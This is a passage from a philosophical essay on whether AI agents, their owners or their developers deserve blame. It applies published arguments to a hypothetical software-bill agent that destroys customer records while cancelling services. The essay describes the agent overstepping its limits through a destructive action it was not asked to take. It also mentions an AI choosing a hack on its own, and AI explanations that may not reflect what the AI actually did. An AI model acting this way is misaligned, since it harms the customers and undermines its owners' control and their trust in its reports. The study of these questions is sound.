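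Hakli and Mäkelä say the argument doesn't excuse everyone, even though humans don't choose their genes or upbringing either, because the kind of influence matters. They imagine a man who absorbs the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he reflects on what he has done, gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could give up its built-in objective in the same way.

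But they also say that the source of an imposed value need not be an agent, which makes it hard to exclude evolution. People are born with an aversion to pain and a need for company, and they can't get rid of either by deciding to. The mercenary gave up his father's values, but the discomfort that made him reconsider may have come from a concern for others that he never chose. If such drives don't prevent him from being responsible, it is probably because they leave him enough room to decide how to live. A robot with a broad enough objective might have that room too.

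*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) defines design as an agent's intentional creation or modification of something to give it a function. Evolution is not an agent, so it does not design anything in this sense. Someone could insist that this difference matters, but it is unclear why a designer's intention should matter if the resulting minds are alike. Beth's story is persuasive partly because the brainwashers destroyed values that she already had, whereas a new robot has none to lose. Some philosophers judge autonomy only by an agent's present state, such as whether its actions fit its deeper values, so they can say that even the brainwashed Beth is autonomous.

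Gudmunsen concludes that designed systems are generally not responsible, but that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents. Much depends on how far the designer's purpose explains what the agent does. If a scientist alters one gene in an embryo to make the future person resistant to cancer, that person is as responsible as anyone else, because the alteration explains very little of their behaviour. The software-bill agent is at the other extreme, since the job its developer built it for explains nearly everything it does.

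If the argument from design succeeds, an agent that works alone is no more responsible than one that asks first, because the developer gave both their objectives. But the argument does not automatically make the developer responsible for the loss. The dean is to blame for Beth's long hours because he planned them. The developer planned for the agent to cancel unused services, not to destroy records, so the developer's blame still depends on whether it should have foreseen the danger.

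### Can something without consciousness deserve blame?

Himma argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009) that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can consciously experience states such as pride and shame. Semler disagrees in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), arguing that something without any experiences could still act, have moral concepts, understand morality and respond to moral reasons. Semler points out that drivers press the brake without being aware of every press, and that a person can believe Switzerland is a country without feeling anything in particular.

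These requirements are demanding. An agent that leaves the customer records alone only because its instructions forbid deleting them is following a rule. To respond to a moral reason, it would have to understand that losing the records wrongs the customers.

The functionalist view requires less for moral agency. Noh (2025) describes it in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* as the view that some existing AI systems should count as moral agents because treating them as such benefits the people their actions affect. On this view, humans who are causally accountable for those actions can deserve blame and face sanctions even if they did not intend them. Noh's meta-analysis of psychological experiments found that ordinary people judge in much the same way. They treat some AIs as moral agents without attributing consciousness or free will to them. They also hold users, programmers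 and manufacturers responsible, even when they don't see what those people did as wrongful.

This agreement can't justify the functionalist view, because the question is whether ordinary judgments are right. The promised benefit could justify it, but the customers who lost their records would benefit mainly from a person or company having to answer for the loss. It is unclear what they would gain from also calling the agent a moral agent. Holding people accountable for harm they neither intended nor carelessly caused is closer to liability without fault than to blame.

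### Blame as training

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from how people hold each other responsible. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. Breaking the promise is wrong whether or not the friend resents it, but the sting of the friend's disapproval gives the man another reason to keep his promises in future. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly influences only people's behaviour, not their reasons for it.

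Gogoshin argues that if reliably following moral rules is enough to make a human a responsible member of the moral community, it should be enough for a robot. This does not mean that such robots are feasible or that they would have all the rights of humans. Gogoshin treats full moral autonomy as a higher standard that people don't have to meet to count as responsible.

But people do care about reasons. In the stories about George and Jarvis, their blame depended partly on what the agent intended or knew. Gogoshin could reply, largely correctly, that outside experiments people can only infer intentions from behaviour. But people who do this are still considering intent, and with an AI they may also have other evidence, such as how its developer built it and what information it had.

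### What the word "agent" can hide

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject the assumption in most of these arguments that agency is a property a machine either has or lacks. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to others in social settings, and that agency is inseparable from accountability. People may praise or blame an agent for what it did, expect it to give reasons, or hold it to a duty. Only one of the six 1990s definitions of AI agents they compare includes any form of accountability.

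They suggest asking whether users would blame or praise an agent, whether it could truly answer for its actions, and even whether they would give it a present and expect one in return. An AI can easily produce an explanation when asked, but the explanation may have little to do with what it did earlier. Timaite and Castelle add that the models available when they wrote did not keep learning during use, so blaming one would have little effect. This is also a problem for any account that treats blame as a kind of training. Blame might still change a model, but only by persuading its developer to retrain it.

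Calling a system an agent can also benefit its maker. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their AI agents do. They think legal personhood for AI agents would make agency washing easier. They favour licensing instead, and point to California, which has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate.

A company's motive for describing its product as autonomous does not make the description false. The agent given one instruction, for example, does choose which services to cancel. In several experiments, people who blamed an AI more did not blame the humans any less, so describing AI as an agent may deflect less blame than Timaite and Castelle fear.

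Their theory also makes it harder to say that anyone is wrong to blame an AI. They accept that language models are agents for the researchers who treat them as agents. By the same reasoning, the software-bill agent is an agent for a customer who sincerely holds it to account. A better objection to that customer is practical and applies whatever agency is. An AI that can't answer for the loss leaves the customer without an explanation or compensation.

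### Who deserves blame for the lost records?

The table applies these arguments to the two main versions of the software-bill story.

| Argument | Agent asks first | Agent works alone after one instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Owner responsible if able to judge the request | Nobody responsible if neither owner nor developer could have predicted the loss |
| Leveringhaus | Owner responsible for a risk knowingly approved | Owner responsible for knowingly leaving the agent alone |
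| Hakli and Mäkelä | Agent not responsible | Agent not responsible |
| Functionalist view described by Noh | Agent may be a moral agent; owner and developer accountable | Same |
| Gogoshin | Agent responsible if it can reliably follow moral rules | Same |
| Timaite and Castelle | Developer should not avoid accountability by calling the product an agent | Same, though the agent's independence makes this easier to try |

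The owner's responsibility depends most on whether the agent asks before acting. Sparrow thinks human approval would avoid the problem with weapons for a while, but points out that a fighter pilot may rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, the pilot may not be responsible for firing. An owner who approves the cancellation of an "unused" service similarly relies on the agent, but has far more time to check.

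Matthias doubts that human checks are a general solution. A machine that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is useful because no pathologist is available to check its results. The owner of a small firm doesn't have that excuse for not checking.

In the one-instruction version, the owner has less control over the cancellation but chose to give up that control. Drunk drivers also have less control, but this doesn't excuse them, because they chose to drink. The comparison is harsh because delegating work, unlike drunk driving, is often sensible. Still, people should consider whether it was reasonable to let the agent act alone before blaming the owner less.

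The views differ about the developer mainly on whether it must have done something wrong to be accountable. Matthias and Sparrow would excuse a careful developer that disclosed the agent's limits, but on the functionalist view it could still be accountable. In the ask-first version, a developer might also argue that the owner took over responsibility by approving the request. On Matthias's account of operating manuals, this argument works only if the request described what would happen.

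Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more when it chose the hack itself. That increase is fair only if the AI can deserve blame. Autonomy makes a decision more fully the agent's own, but that isn't enough to make the agent blameworthy, since the fox's decision to kill the hens was also its own. An agent that cannot understand why losing the records matters deserves no more blame for acting alone than for acting with permission. If an agent did meet Semler's requirements, people could reasonably blame it more for a harmful choice of its own than for one its user ordered.
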